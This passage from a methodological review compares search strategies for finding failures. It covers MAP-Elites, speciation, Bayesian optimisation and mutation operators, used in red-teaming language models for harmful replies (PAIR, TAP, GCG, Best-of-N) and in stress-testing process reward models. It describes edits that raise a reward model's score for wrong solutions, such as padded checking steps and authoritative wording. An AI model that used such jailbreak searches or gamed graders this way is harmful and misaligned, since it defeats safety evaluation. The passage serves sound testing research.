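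The comparison is a limited test of bandits. StraTune's selector had more information than the bandits, because it also read about the errors the current instructions produced. Each bandit had only one run per dataset, and Liu and colleagues warn that scores on mathematics vary between runs. The spreadsheet results can also depend heavily on which training samples a run draws. Rotation scored 52.14 in one run and 45.71 in another. The second run used the same samples as the bandits, and every bandit scored above 45.71.

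StraTune's selector also depended on past results. Without them, its score on mathematics fell from 65.88 to 34.12, far below the score for random choice. Part of that drop may be noise, but the result gives no reason to expect that a language model can choose well from a description of the mistakes alone.

### Mixing Gaussian and heavy-tailed steps

None of the studies described here adaptively mixes Gaussian and heavy-tailed steps in a search for failures. De Nobel and colleagues propose switching between distributions during a run, but only as future work. Böttinger's fuzzer has the closest design. It makes its tails heavier when it stops finding new code, but he reported no results. MoDitector's coarser changes are not evidence about heavy tails, because a distribution without heavy tails can also produce large changes.

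A bandit that rewards every improvement could easily get this choice wrong. On a smooth climb, Gaussian steps will often succeed more frequently, so the bandit will reduce the share of Cauchy steps. Once the search reaches a local optimum, neither kind of step produces an improvement, so the bandit gets no rewards that would shift its preference. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a Cauchy step reached the better region once in 135 tries, while a Gaussian step practically never did. If the bandit had cut the Cauchy share to a minimum of 5%, the escape would take about 2,700 queries on average, compared with 270 for a fixed half-and-half mixture.

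Switching operators when progress stalls may therefore work better than learning which to use. The search could take mostly Gaussian steps while the score is rising and switch to mostly Cauchy steps after, say, 50 queries without improvement. This rule would avoid having to estimate which distribution works better. The tester would still have to choose how long to wait before switching, and the long steps might not help at all in high-dimensional spaces.

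## How does the search strategy affect which failures are found?

When a search stalls, it can switch to a different parent instead of a different operator. Suppose a search has stored 20 inputs, and its operator can turn only one of them into a failing input, with a 5% chance per try. Using the same operator throughout, the search needs 20 queries on average if it always mutates that input, and 400 if it chooses uniformly at random among all 20. If it keeps mutating one of the other 19, it can't produce a failing input in a single step.

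Search strategies differ in what they store and how they use it to choose the next query.

| Strategy | What it stores | How it chooses the next query |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing | Draws a fresh input |
| Hill-climbing | One input and its score | Mutates that input |
| Population search | Several inputs and their scores | Mutates or combines the better ones |
| Bayesian optimisation | Every input tried and its result | Picks the input that a fitted model rates as most promising |
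| Quality-diversity search | The best input found in each category | Mutates an input from any category |

### Population search

A population can hold inputs from several regions at once, but selection by score alone soon removes this variety. Suppose a search selects parents from a population of 40 in tournaments of two. The best input wins every tournament it enters, so it has about two children per generation. If its descendants score equally well, they make up almost the whole population after about eight generations.

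Some population searches slow this down by using several scores. The widely used NSGA-II ranks inputs highest if no other input beats them on every score at once. Among those, it ranks inputs higher if they are in less crowded parts of the score range.

*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) uses NSGA-II to test the vision software that a laptop-refurbishing robot uses to find screws in photographs. The paper's tool, PROBE, adds a soft-edged patch of colour to a photograph. Each patch is defined by seven numbers: two for its position, one each for its radius and softness, and three for the colour shift. PROBE searches for small, faint patches that lower the detector's confidence and make its boxes fit the objects less well.

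PROBE and random sampling each evaluated 20,000 patches per run, with ten runs on every photograph. The table compares them on three detectors trained on different data. Patch size is the share of the image affected, multiplied by the strength of the change relative to the maximum allowed.

| Detector | Failure rate, PROBE | Failure rate, random | Failing patch size, PROBE | Failing patch size, random |
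|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.0112 | 0.0152 |
| Non-screw objects added | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |
| Fixtures added | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0039 | 0.0152 |

These rates describe the 40 patches that each run returned, not all 20,000 it tried. By design, NSGA-II keeps some tiny patches that do little damage, so many of the 40 were unlikely to cause a failure. The comparison also depends on how the random baseline selected its 40. Still, PROBE found more failures with smaller patches on all three detectors, which is good evidence that guidance helped.

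The patches also worked on other detectors, so at least some of the weaknesses PROBE found were not specific to one detector. On a separate set of 25 photographs, patches that PROBE developed against the second detector caused the first detector to fail 29.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for random patches.

But its objectives did not reward finding different types of failure. On the detector trained only on screws, about two-thirds of the failures were objects with the wrong label. The patches in the population differed mainly in how they traded damage against size.

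### A model of where failures lie

Hill-climbing discards almost all of its earlier results, whereas Bayesian optimisation fits a model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next query. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of an untried input from the scores of similar inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

The tester supplies a similarity function, such as exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) for two inputs at distance d. The length ℓ sets how far the influence of one result extends. Let **s** be the past scores, K the similarities among the past inputs, and **k** the similarities between those inputs and a new input x. If the scores have mean 0 and variance 1 before the search begins, and v is the variance of the noise, the prediction and its uncertainty are:

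```
μ(x)  = kᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ s
σ²(x) = 1 − kᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k
```

A common rule for choosing the next query is to maximise the upper confidence bound:

```
a(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)
```

Suppose the search has made one noise-free query, which scored 1. An untried input 0.5ℓ away has a predicted score of 0.88 and an uncertainty of 0.47, while one 3ℓ away has a predicted score of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 1.00. The search chooses the input with the higher sum of predicted score and κ times uncertainty. With κ = 1 it chooses the nearer input (1.35 against 1.01), and with κ = 2 it chooses the farther one (2.01 against 1.82).

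This strategy can keep the same mutation operator. The operator proposes many children, the model ranks them without querying the system, and the search sends only the best one to the system. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, choose changes to images this way, although their method also reads the classifier's internals. They argue that greedy search tends to keep following one promising direction and finding similar failures, while the uncertainty term keeps other directions under consideration.

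The uncertainty term is also useful with a yes-or-no judge. Before the first failure, every predicted score is the same, but the uncertainty is lower near inputs that have already passed. The search therefore spreads out, whereas an elitist loop moves without direction. Spreading out helps if failures form regions, because the search wastes fewer queries on near-duplicates.

The computation for a Gaussian process grows roughly with the cube of the number of results, so Duan and colleagues use an approximation. When inputs have many dimensions, most are far from every earlier query, so the model has little data to predict from. Bayesian optimisation is therefore most useful when each query is slow and a few settings describe the input.

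### AutoODD and patterns in failures

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combines a Gaussian-process model with a language model that chooses test cases. The language model picks one keyword from each of several categories, and the program turns the keywords into an image and records whether the tested system fails. In a fixed share ε of steps, the program instead chooses the input using the Gaussian processes.

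The first experiment used handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. Martin and colleagues trained three classifiers: one without any 7s, one without any cyan digits, and one without ten random combinations of digit and colour. AutoODD found failures much faster when the missing examples shared a digit or a colour.

A search can find all the failures in fewer queries by using a pattern among them. If exactly ten of the 100 combinations fail, random sampling without repeats needs about nine queries to find the first and about 92 to find them all. If all ten are the cyan combinations and the search tries only cyan after the first failure, it needs nine more queries, or about 18 in total.

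The experiment may exaggerate the difference, because the classifier with random gaps had probably seen every digit and every colour in other combinations. It may have classified some of the missing combinations correctly, leaving fewer failures to find. AutoODD also fits a separate Gaussian process to each category. This model can represent "cyan fails" but not "7 fails only when it is cyan", so AutoODD has particular difficulty with scattered combinations.

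The second experiment tested AirTrack, which detects other aircraft in camera images. Five categories, such as cloud cover and season, gave 1,440 combinations. Here the language model found many more failures with forced steps than without them. Martin and colleagues attribute this to extra exploration, which helps when failures form separate clusters. Without forced steps, the search tended to follow the pattern it had already found.

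The search did worse when the language model chose when to consult the Gaussian processes than when steps were forced, partly because the model sometimes repeated earlier inputs. The Gaussian processes mattered more in the larger space. In the smaller one, with 100 combinations, random forced steps worked about as well as those informed by the Gaussian processes.

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of a forced step. In its algorithm, the step chooses the input with the highest predicted chance of failure, weighted by how common that input is in real use, but in its discussion, the step chooses the most uncertain input. The two rules would behave very differently, because the first could keep returning to a known cluster. The results support forcing the search away from the language model's own choices, but they don't establish which rule to use.

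### How MAP-Elites works

Quality-diversity search stores the best input it finds in each of many categories. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). They presented it as a way to map how performance varies across a space of features and warned that their experimental data were preliminary.

1. Choose the features that should vary, and divide their ranges into cells.
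2. Evaluate some starting inputs and put the best one for each cell into the archive.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate its input.
4. Query the system with the child, score the result and work out which cell the child belongs to.
5. Store the child if its cell is empty or if it beats the input already there.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the queries run out, then return the whole archive.

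MAP-Elites applies elitist selection separately in each cell. If a parent scores 0.8 and its child scores 0.2, hill-climbing rejects the child. MAP-Elites keeps the child if it is the first input in its cell, and the child may later lead to a failure that the parent could not reach. The drawback is that the search divides its queries among the cells, so with 15,000 queries and 625 filled cells, each cell supplies a parent only 24 times on average.

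The tester's choice of features determines what kind of variety the archive can contain. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi and colleagues score each prompt for indirectness and claimed authority, and use the two scores to place it in a 25 × 25 grid. Two prompts with the same scores therefore compete for one cell, even if they cause completely different harms. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) define cells by combining 14 categories of harm in the reply with 11 styles of prompt. They also keep several prompts in each cell and, once a cell is full, replace the lowest-scoring one. Their system trains the models that write the prompts, so its results do not show how much the archive contributes on its own.

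### MAP-Elites on three language models

Munshi and colleagues started from 100 harmful prompts and ran 15,000 iterations on each of three language models. Their search shifted a prompt along one of the two axes in half of its draws and used paraphrasing, entity substitution, adversarial suffixes, crossover and semantic interpolation in 10% each. Two judge models rated each reply in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the prompt's score. A cell counted as failing if its highest-scoring prompt scored above 0.5.

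One study compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and three attack methods, each with the same query budget. PAIR uses a language model to refine a prompt repeatedly, TAP explores a branching tree of refinements, and GCG uses gradients to optimise a string added to the prompt. Coverage is the share of the 625 cells that each method filled.

| Method | Llama-3-8B coverage | Failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B coverage | Failing cells | GPT-5-Mini coverage | Failing cells |
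|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.28% | 30 | 0.80% | 3 | 9.01% | 0 |
| GCG | 7.20% | 173 | 34.72% | 0 | – | – |
| TAP | 41.76% | 255 | 25.60% | 68 | 30.08% | 0 |
| PAIR | 61.44% | 291 | 63.20% | 73 | 58.56% | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.04% | 370 | 36.32% | 146 | 72.32% | 0 |

At least one of the two figures in the GCG row for Llama-3-8B is wrong. A coverage of 7.20% means GCG filled 45 cells in total, so it cannot have filled 173 failing ones. The row should not count in the comparison.

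On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites found twice as many failing cells as PAIR, although it filled fewer cells overall (227 versus 395). On Llama-3-8B, the two methods filled nearly the same number of cells, and MAP-Elites found 27% more failing ones.

Coverage also seems to depend on the tested model's replies. A prompt's position in the grid depends only on the prompt, yet random sampling filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B and five on GPT-OSS-20B. The listed settings include a quality threshold of 0.05 for empty cells, so the program may have counted a cell as empty if its best reply scored below that. Coverage here probably doesn't measure exploration alone.

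On GPT-5-Mini, every method with a reported result stopped at exactly 0.50, which may be partly due to the scoring. The settings suggest that half of each score came from the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and half from their probabilities. If so, a reply that both judges voted safe could never score above 0.50. The result still suggests that the judges found few clear failures, but the search may have been following small differences in their confidence.

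The QD-Score, a common summary of an archive, adds up the scores of all filled cells. GPT-5-Mini's archive contains no failing cells, but its 452 moderate scores add up to a QD-Score of 213.2, higher than GPT-OSS-20B's 165.8. For failure search, the number of failing cells is therefore easier to interpret.

MAP-Elites did well against these baselines, but the experiment does not show why. Munshi and colleagues report no ablation of their six operators, so the results support the method as a whole but provide little evidence about any one operator. Replacing the harm score with a toxicity classifier reduced the number of failing cells on Llama-3-8B from 370 to 288. They also replaced the whole search with random sampling, which removes the operators and the archive together. Half of MAP-Elites' mutations moved prompts along the axes that define the cells, while PAIR and TAP were designed to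 find harmful replies, not to fill this grid.

The main table also doesn't report the spread, which could be large. In smaller tests with 3,000 queries and three runs per model, the number of failing cells averaged 146 on Mistral Large 3 (standard deviation 77) and 85 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (standard deviation 1.2).

### Letting groups form during the search

MAP-Elites needs its categories defined in advance. Speciation, another way to preserve variety, groups similar inputs as the search finds them and makes them compete mainly within their own group. Shelar and Desell (2026) added speciation to ToxSearch in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* and called the result ToxSearch-S.

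Each species has a leader, its highest-scoring prompt. The distance between two prompts is

```
distance = 0.7 × wording distance + 0.3 × reply distance
```

The wording distance compares the prompts' sentence embeddings, and the reply distance compares eight Perspective API scores for the replies. Both range from 0 to 1. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, where five or more similar prompts can form a new species. A species can hold up to 25 prompts. After seven unsuccessful generations, the search stops choosing parents from a species, so the other species get more of the queries.

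The groups depend far more on wording than the weights suggest. In a later study, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) found a median wording distance of 0.434 and a median reply distance of 0.022 among their 100 starting prompts. After weighting, these contribute about 0.304 and 0.007 to the combined distance. At the start of a search, two prompts therefore belong to different species almost entirely because their wording differs.

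The first study reported a large benefit from speciation. Over five runs of 50 generations, the highest toxicity was about 0.73 with speciation and 0.47 without it. The prompts found with speciation also covered more topics. But each toxicity figure is the maximum across all the runs, so one exceptional run could produce most of the difference.

The later study, with seven runs of about 1,000 evaluations per method, did not reproduce the higher peak. The median peak was lower with speciation than without it, but not significantly. ToxSearch and ToxSearch-S use the same mutation and recombination operators, so comparing them is one of the cleaner tests of a search strategy. These results give no reason to expect speciation to find more severe failures within 1,000 queries.

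The evidence on variety is also mixed. Shelar and Desell compared the 50 most toxic prompts from each ToxSearch-S run with those from RainbowPlus, which stores prompts in a fixed grid of risk categories and attack styles. RainbowPlus's prompts were further apart on average, but ToxSearch-S's formed more clusters. A cluster requires at least three similar prompts, so 50 completely different prompts would form none, and a higher count can mean more groups of near-duplicates rather than more kinds of failure. The two systems also use different operators to rewrite prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search strategy. A significant increase in clusters over ordinary ToxSearch would have been more useful evidence, but the study reports none.

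With four parallel workers instead of one, the search finished about 3.2 times faster and ended with significantly more species, but its peak toxicity did not reliably change. Because the number of species depended on how the program ran, it is not a reliable count of distinct failures.

### Choosing a strategy for a goal

When a tester needs only one failure, the choice of search depends first on how common failures are. If 1% of inputs fail, random sampling has an 87% chance of finding one within 200 queries, so a more elaborate search would help little. If failures are rarer and the judge gives graded scores, hill-climbing with restarts is a reasonable choice. Occasional long steps suit a search for one failure when the input has few settings. When each query takes minutes, a Gaussian process can make better use of the results. This is consistent with Weiss and colleagues' tests on timing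 bugs, where the method that learned from all earlier results did best.

Finding the worst failure requires more refinement, so the search should take smaller steps as it improves. It should also generate more queries from its best parents than MAP-Elites does. If the system or judge is noisy, the tester should rerun the top inputs.

An archive or a set of species is better suited to finding many kinds of failure, and the useful step length then depends on the size of the categories. In a 25 × 25 grid, each cell is 0.04 wide. A step of 0.01 along one axis, from a random position in a cell, leaves that cell 25% of the time. Such steps mostly improve the prompt already there, while a step of 0.1 lands two or three cells away and can fill an empty one. A mixture of short and long steps is therefore attractive. Munshi and colleagues did not compare different sizes of shift, so their results cannot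 show whether a heavy-tailed mixture would work better than two fixed lengths.

The number of categories should also match the query budget. With 200 queries, a 25 × 25 grid would stay mostly empty with any search operator, while a 5 × 5 grid allows eight queries per cell.

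## How can two operators be compared fairly?

A fair test of two mutation operators changes only the operator. Both searches use the same seeds, rule for selecting parents, judge and total budget. Each operator needs its own step scale, which the tester should choose on separate seeds before the comparison.

### Tuning both operators

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the search is at a local optimum at 0, and the only better inputs lie between 6 and 7. The table gives the chance that a single step lands in the better region. In the last column, the tuned scale is the same but the better region lies between 20 and 21, as might happen on a new system.

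| Step | Scale 1 | Scale tuned to this region (about 6.5) | Same tuned scale, new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 in a billion | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| Cauchy | 0.74% | 2.5% | 0.45% |

Comparing the tuned Cauchy with the untuned Gaussian would make the Cauchy look about 25 million times as likely to succeed. Nearly all of that lead comes from tuning the scale, because the Gaussian is 1.5 times as likely to succeed when both are tuned. The Cauchy's heavy tail helps when the scale is wrong, but a tester can see this benefit only on data not used for tuning.

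Even careful studies may tune the operators unequally. De Nobel and colleagues corrected one constant in CMA-ES for the Cauchy's longer steps but left the other parameters at values designed for Gaussian steps. Their one-parent search started with σ = 2 for every distribution. In ten dimensions, a typical first step was therefore about 24 units long with the Cauchy and 6 with the Gaussian, in a domain 10 units wide. The search soon adapts σ, so this difference probably matters little over a long run, but it could determine which operator wins in a comparison with only 200 queries.

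### Counting every call

The budget should include the model calls an operator makes, as well as calls to the tested system and the judge. Testing a dictionary substitution takes two calls, one to the system and one to the judge. Free rewriting in ToxSearch took about 1.8 attempts per valid prompt, so testing a rewrite takes about 3.8 calls. With 3,800 calls, a tester could try 1,900 substitutions or about 1,000 rewrites. Rewriting would have to find about 1.9 times as many failures per prompt tested to match substitution. If some calls cost more than others, the tester can weight them by price.

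Unequal numbers of attempts can by themselves create a large difference in success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how a model samples its replies, succeeded on 89% of prompts, and GCG succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies per prompt and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got one reply after its optimisation. If one reply in 100 succeeds, 392 replies include at least one success 98% of the time.

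Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different judge. A comparison of operators should therefore include a baseline that resends each seed unchanged.

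The seeds also need checking. Many of those 160 prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so a helpful reply to one of them was not a failure.

### Four ways to measure success

Operators can be good at different things, so the tester has to decide what to count.

- Time to first failure is the number of queries up to and including the first confirmed failure.
- Confirmed failures per query is the number of failures that survive checking, divided by the number of queries.
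- Distinct failures is the number of different kinds found, under a grouping rule fixed in advance.
- Worst score is the highest score among the confirmed failures.

Suppose operator A makes small changes, operator B makes large ones, and each gets 1,000 queries. The results could look like this:

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to first failure | 150 | 40 | B |
| Confirmed failures per 1,000 queries | 30 | 12 | A |
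| Distinct failures | 3 | 8 | B |
| Worst score | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |

Neither operator is better overall. Operator B reaches a failing region sooner and visits more such regions, while operator A produces many variants of the failures it finds, some of them worse than the originals.

The tester should choose the main measure before running the experiment. If two operators are equally good and the tester checks four independent measures at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

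### Repeated runs, and runs that find nothing

A single run is weak evidence, because one lucky child early on can affect the rest of the search. Failures from the same run are also often near-copies, so 40 failures are not 40 independent observations. The tester should repeat the whole search many times and treat each run as one observation.

Bootstrapping is a simple way to get a confidence interval from such runs. A program samples the runs with replacement until it has as many as the experiment had, then recalculates the difference between the operators. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. For independent queries, a standard interval for proportions is enough. For example, ten confirmed failures in 5,000 independent queries are compatible with a true rate from about 0.11% to 0.37%.

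Running operators A and B on the same seeds allows a seed-by-seed comparison. Suppose that on 100 seeds, only A finds a failure on 12 and only B finds one on 4. The other 84 seeds don't help separate the operators, because both succeed or both fail. If A and B were equally good, the 16 seeds on which they differ would still split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. Ranking operators during a run is even harder, since each may get only a few dozen trials.

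Runs that end without a failure must stay in the analysis. Suppose each operator gets ten runs of up to 1,000 queries. Operator A finds a failure in six runs, after 200 queries on average, and operator B finds one in all ten, after 400. Averaging only the successful runs makes A look twice as fast. A better estimate divides all the queries used by the number of successful runs:

```
A: (6 × 200 + 4 × 1,000) / 6 ≈ 867
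B: (10 × 400) / 10 = 400
```

This estimates the average number of queries needed to find a failure if the tester restarts every unsuccessful run after 1,000 queries. Ten runs per operator is still a small sample. If one operator succeeds in six runs and the other in all ten, the difference has a p-value of about 0.09.

A survival curve avoids averaging by plotting the share of runs still without a failure after each query. In Khandelwal's curve for AdversaBench, 60% of instruction-following seeds had not produced a failure after one attempt, compared with 10% in the other categories.

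### When most reported failures are false

Judge errors can easily outnumber real failures when failures are rare. Let p be the true failure rate, d the share of real failures that the judge detects, and f its false-alarm rate on replies that are not failures. The expected share of replies that the judge flags is

```
flagged = d·p + f·(1 − p)
```

Suppose a search makes 5,000 queries, the true failure rate is 0.2%, and the judge detects every failure but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. About 10 of the flagged replies are real failures and 50 are false alarms, so about one in six is real.

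This badly distorts comparisons. An operator that finds twice as many real failures raises the flagged total only from 60 to 70. An operator that finds no extra failures but elicits odd replies that raise the false-alarm rate to 1.5% would get 85 flags and look like the best of the three. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that attacks using nonsense strings may well have this effect, because they can lead the tested model to give confused replies that judges mistake for harmful ones.

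A second judge with the same error rates could check the 60 flagged replies. If its errors were independent, it would repeat only 1% of the 50 false alarms, leaving 10 real failures and an average of 0.5 false ones. If the two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both raise a false alarm on the same reply is

```
f² + ρ·f·(1 − f)
```

| Error correlation | False alarms left | Share of flagged replies that are real |
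|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.21 | 11 | 48% |
| 0.56 | 28 | 26% |
| 1 | 50 | 17% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which language models chose the better of two replies. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although these three models come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time.

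These correlations may not apply to much rarer errors. The three frontier judges made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If that ratio held at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the second judge would fail to reject only about four false alarms, not 28. A tester would have to measure how often the judges' errors overlap on replies from the actual search.

Adding more judges brings diminishing returns. With n judges and an average error correlation ρ, the panel contains roughly as much information as this many independent judges:

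```
n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so the figures may differ for failure detection.

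A person can read all 60 flagged replies and remove the false alarms, but this does not recover missed failures, which can also be common. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 replies, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled harmful. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Missed, out of 48 | False alarms, out of 992 | Share of flagged replies that were harmful |
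|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |

The choice of judge changed which model looked more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The rates from human labels were similar, at 4.2% and 5.0%. One researcher did all the human labeling, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about what counts as harmful. Still, the choice of judge could reverse the ranking of two operators in the same way.

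### Why a search collects its judge's mistakes

A search that maximises the judge's score will often raise the false-alarm rate above its usual level. The score reflects both the real severity of a reply and the judge's error, so selecting the highest scores also favours replies that the judge greatly overrated. Suppose a harmless reply scores highly because it is full of technical jargon. The search keeps its prompt as a parent, and the prompts derived from it produce more jargon. Real failures multiply in the same way, but in the example above false alarms outnumber them five to one at the start.

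Making many attempts has a similar effect. If every reply is harmless and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%, 200 attempts include at least one false alarm 87% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged during attacks on four open models. By the printed counts, people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which samples many randomly altered versions of a prompt, appeared to be the strongest attack, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

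The researchers also report that four other judges performed close to chance on a balanced set of these replies. The judges are probably more accurate in ordinary use, because one judge had already rated every reply in this set harmful. But a second judge in a failure search has to assess exactly this kind of reply.

One precaution is to guide the search with one judge and confirm the results with another judge or, preferably, a person. Khandelwal confirmed failures with a panel of judges. Any correction for false alarms should estimate their rate separately for each operator, since the judge's errors may differ between operators.

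### A stress test of process reward models

The system under test can itself be a judge. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers use the scores to choose among answers or to train other models. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that make a correct mathematical solution wrong but raise its score. Their operators came from five families:

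- adding a confident but unjustified conclusion
- padding the solution with plausible checking steps
- wrapping the wrong answer in authoritative mathematical language
- replacing the final number with a nearby wrong one
- repeating the wrong answer

Each of the five families had five levels of magnitude, measured for example by the number of checking steps added, which gave a grid of 25 cells. For every solution, MAP-Elites tried one starting edit per family and 40 mutations, a total of 45 evaluations.

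The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 107 correct solutions to school-level word problems. When the overall score was the mean of the step scores, the search found 44 successful edits, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294. When the overall score was the minimum, it found one. The results differ because adding steps can raise the mean but never the minimum. For example, if a solution has four steps with an average score of 0.6, adding four steps that score 0.9 raises the mean to 0.75.

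The minimum gave less protection on harder problems from MATH-500, where the search found 41 successful edits under the mean and 19 under the minimum. But the largest gain under the minimum was only 0.020, compared with 0.232 under the mean.

The 44 edits came from only about 18 problems, so Shihab and Afrin bootstrapped whole problems instead of individual edits. They estimated that 16.8% of problems were exploitable, with an interval from 10.3% to 24.3%. The rate fell to 8.4% when success required the score to rise by more than 0.05.

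They also compared search methods with the same 45 evaluations per problem.

| Search | Average best gain per problem | Cells with a successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 0.021 | 40% |
| Random | 0.022 | 40% |
| Best score only | 0.009 | 18% |
| Every cell in turn | 0.024 | 48% |

MAP-Elites had no advantage here, which is unsurprising when 45 evaluations are enough to try all 25 cells. Earlier figures could be mistaken for evidence of an advantage, because they list an average gain of 0.087 for MAP-Elites and about 0.017 for the methods compared with it. The first average covers only successful edits, while the second covers every problem, and Shihab and Afrin decline to compare the two.

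### What coverage and silence leave open

Trying all 25 cells would not cover the possible texts, because each cell contains countless wordings and problems, and a new kind of edit has no cell. The share of cells filled in *Manifold of Failure* has the same limitation.

Even within a grid, high coverage does not limit how severe the worst remaining failure can be, because that failure may lie in a cell the search missed. Shihab and Afrin showed this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. After they had found and repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst original one.

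A guarantee about untested inputs requires a meaningful distance between inputs and a limit on how fast severity can change with that distance. Suppose every tested edit has severity at most ε, every possible edit lies within distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then no edit can have severity above ε + Lr. For natural language, nobody has a distance for which L and r are both known and small.

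A search that finds no failures also supports only a narrow conclusion. After 5,000 independent queries without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.06%, provided the judge misses nothing. If the judge detects only 27 of every 48 failures, as the HarmBench classifier did, the limit rises to about 0.11%. Both limits apply only to inputs drawn by that operator from those seeds. A Gaussian operator that reaches the failing region once in a billion steps will almost certainly find nothing in 5,000 queries, even if the failures there are large. In an adaptive search, queries depend on earlier results, so the calculation applies only to whole runs.

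A broken test can also make a system look robust. When Shihab and Afrin tried a third reward model, Skywork-o1, their program failed to read its scores and returned zero for every edit, so they excluded the result. Running the whole procedure on an input known to fail would expose this kind of fault.

Yields measured on older or smaller models do not describe current frontier systems. ToxSearch and AdversaBench both tested Llama 3.1 8B, and Khandelwal chose a weak model so that failures would be common. Even the ranking of operators may change on a stronger system, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged replies as real failures become rarer. With the judge described above, 5,000 queries to a model that fails half the time give about 2,500 real failures and 25 false alarms. If the failure rate is 0.002%, the same number of queries gives on average 0.1 real failures and 50 false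 alarms, so a comparison of flagged replies would mostly show which operator causes more false alarms.
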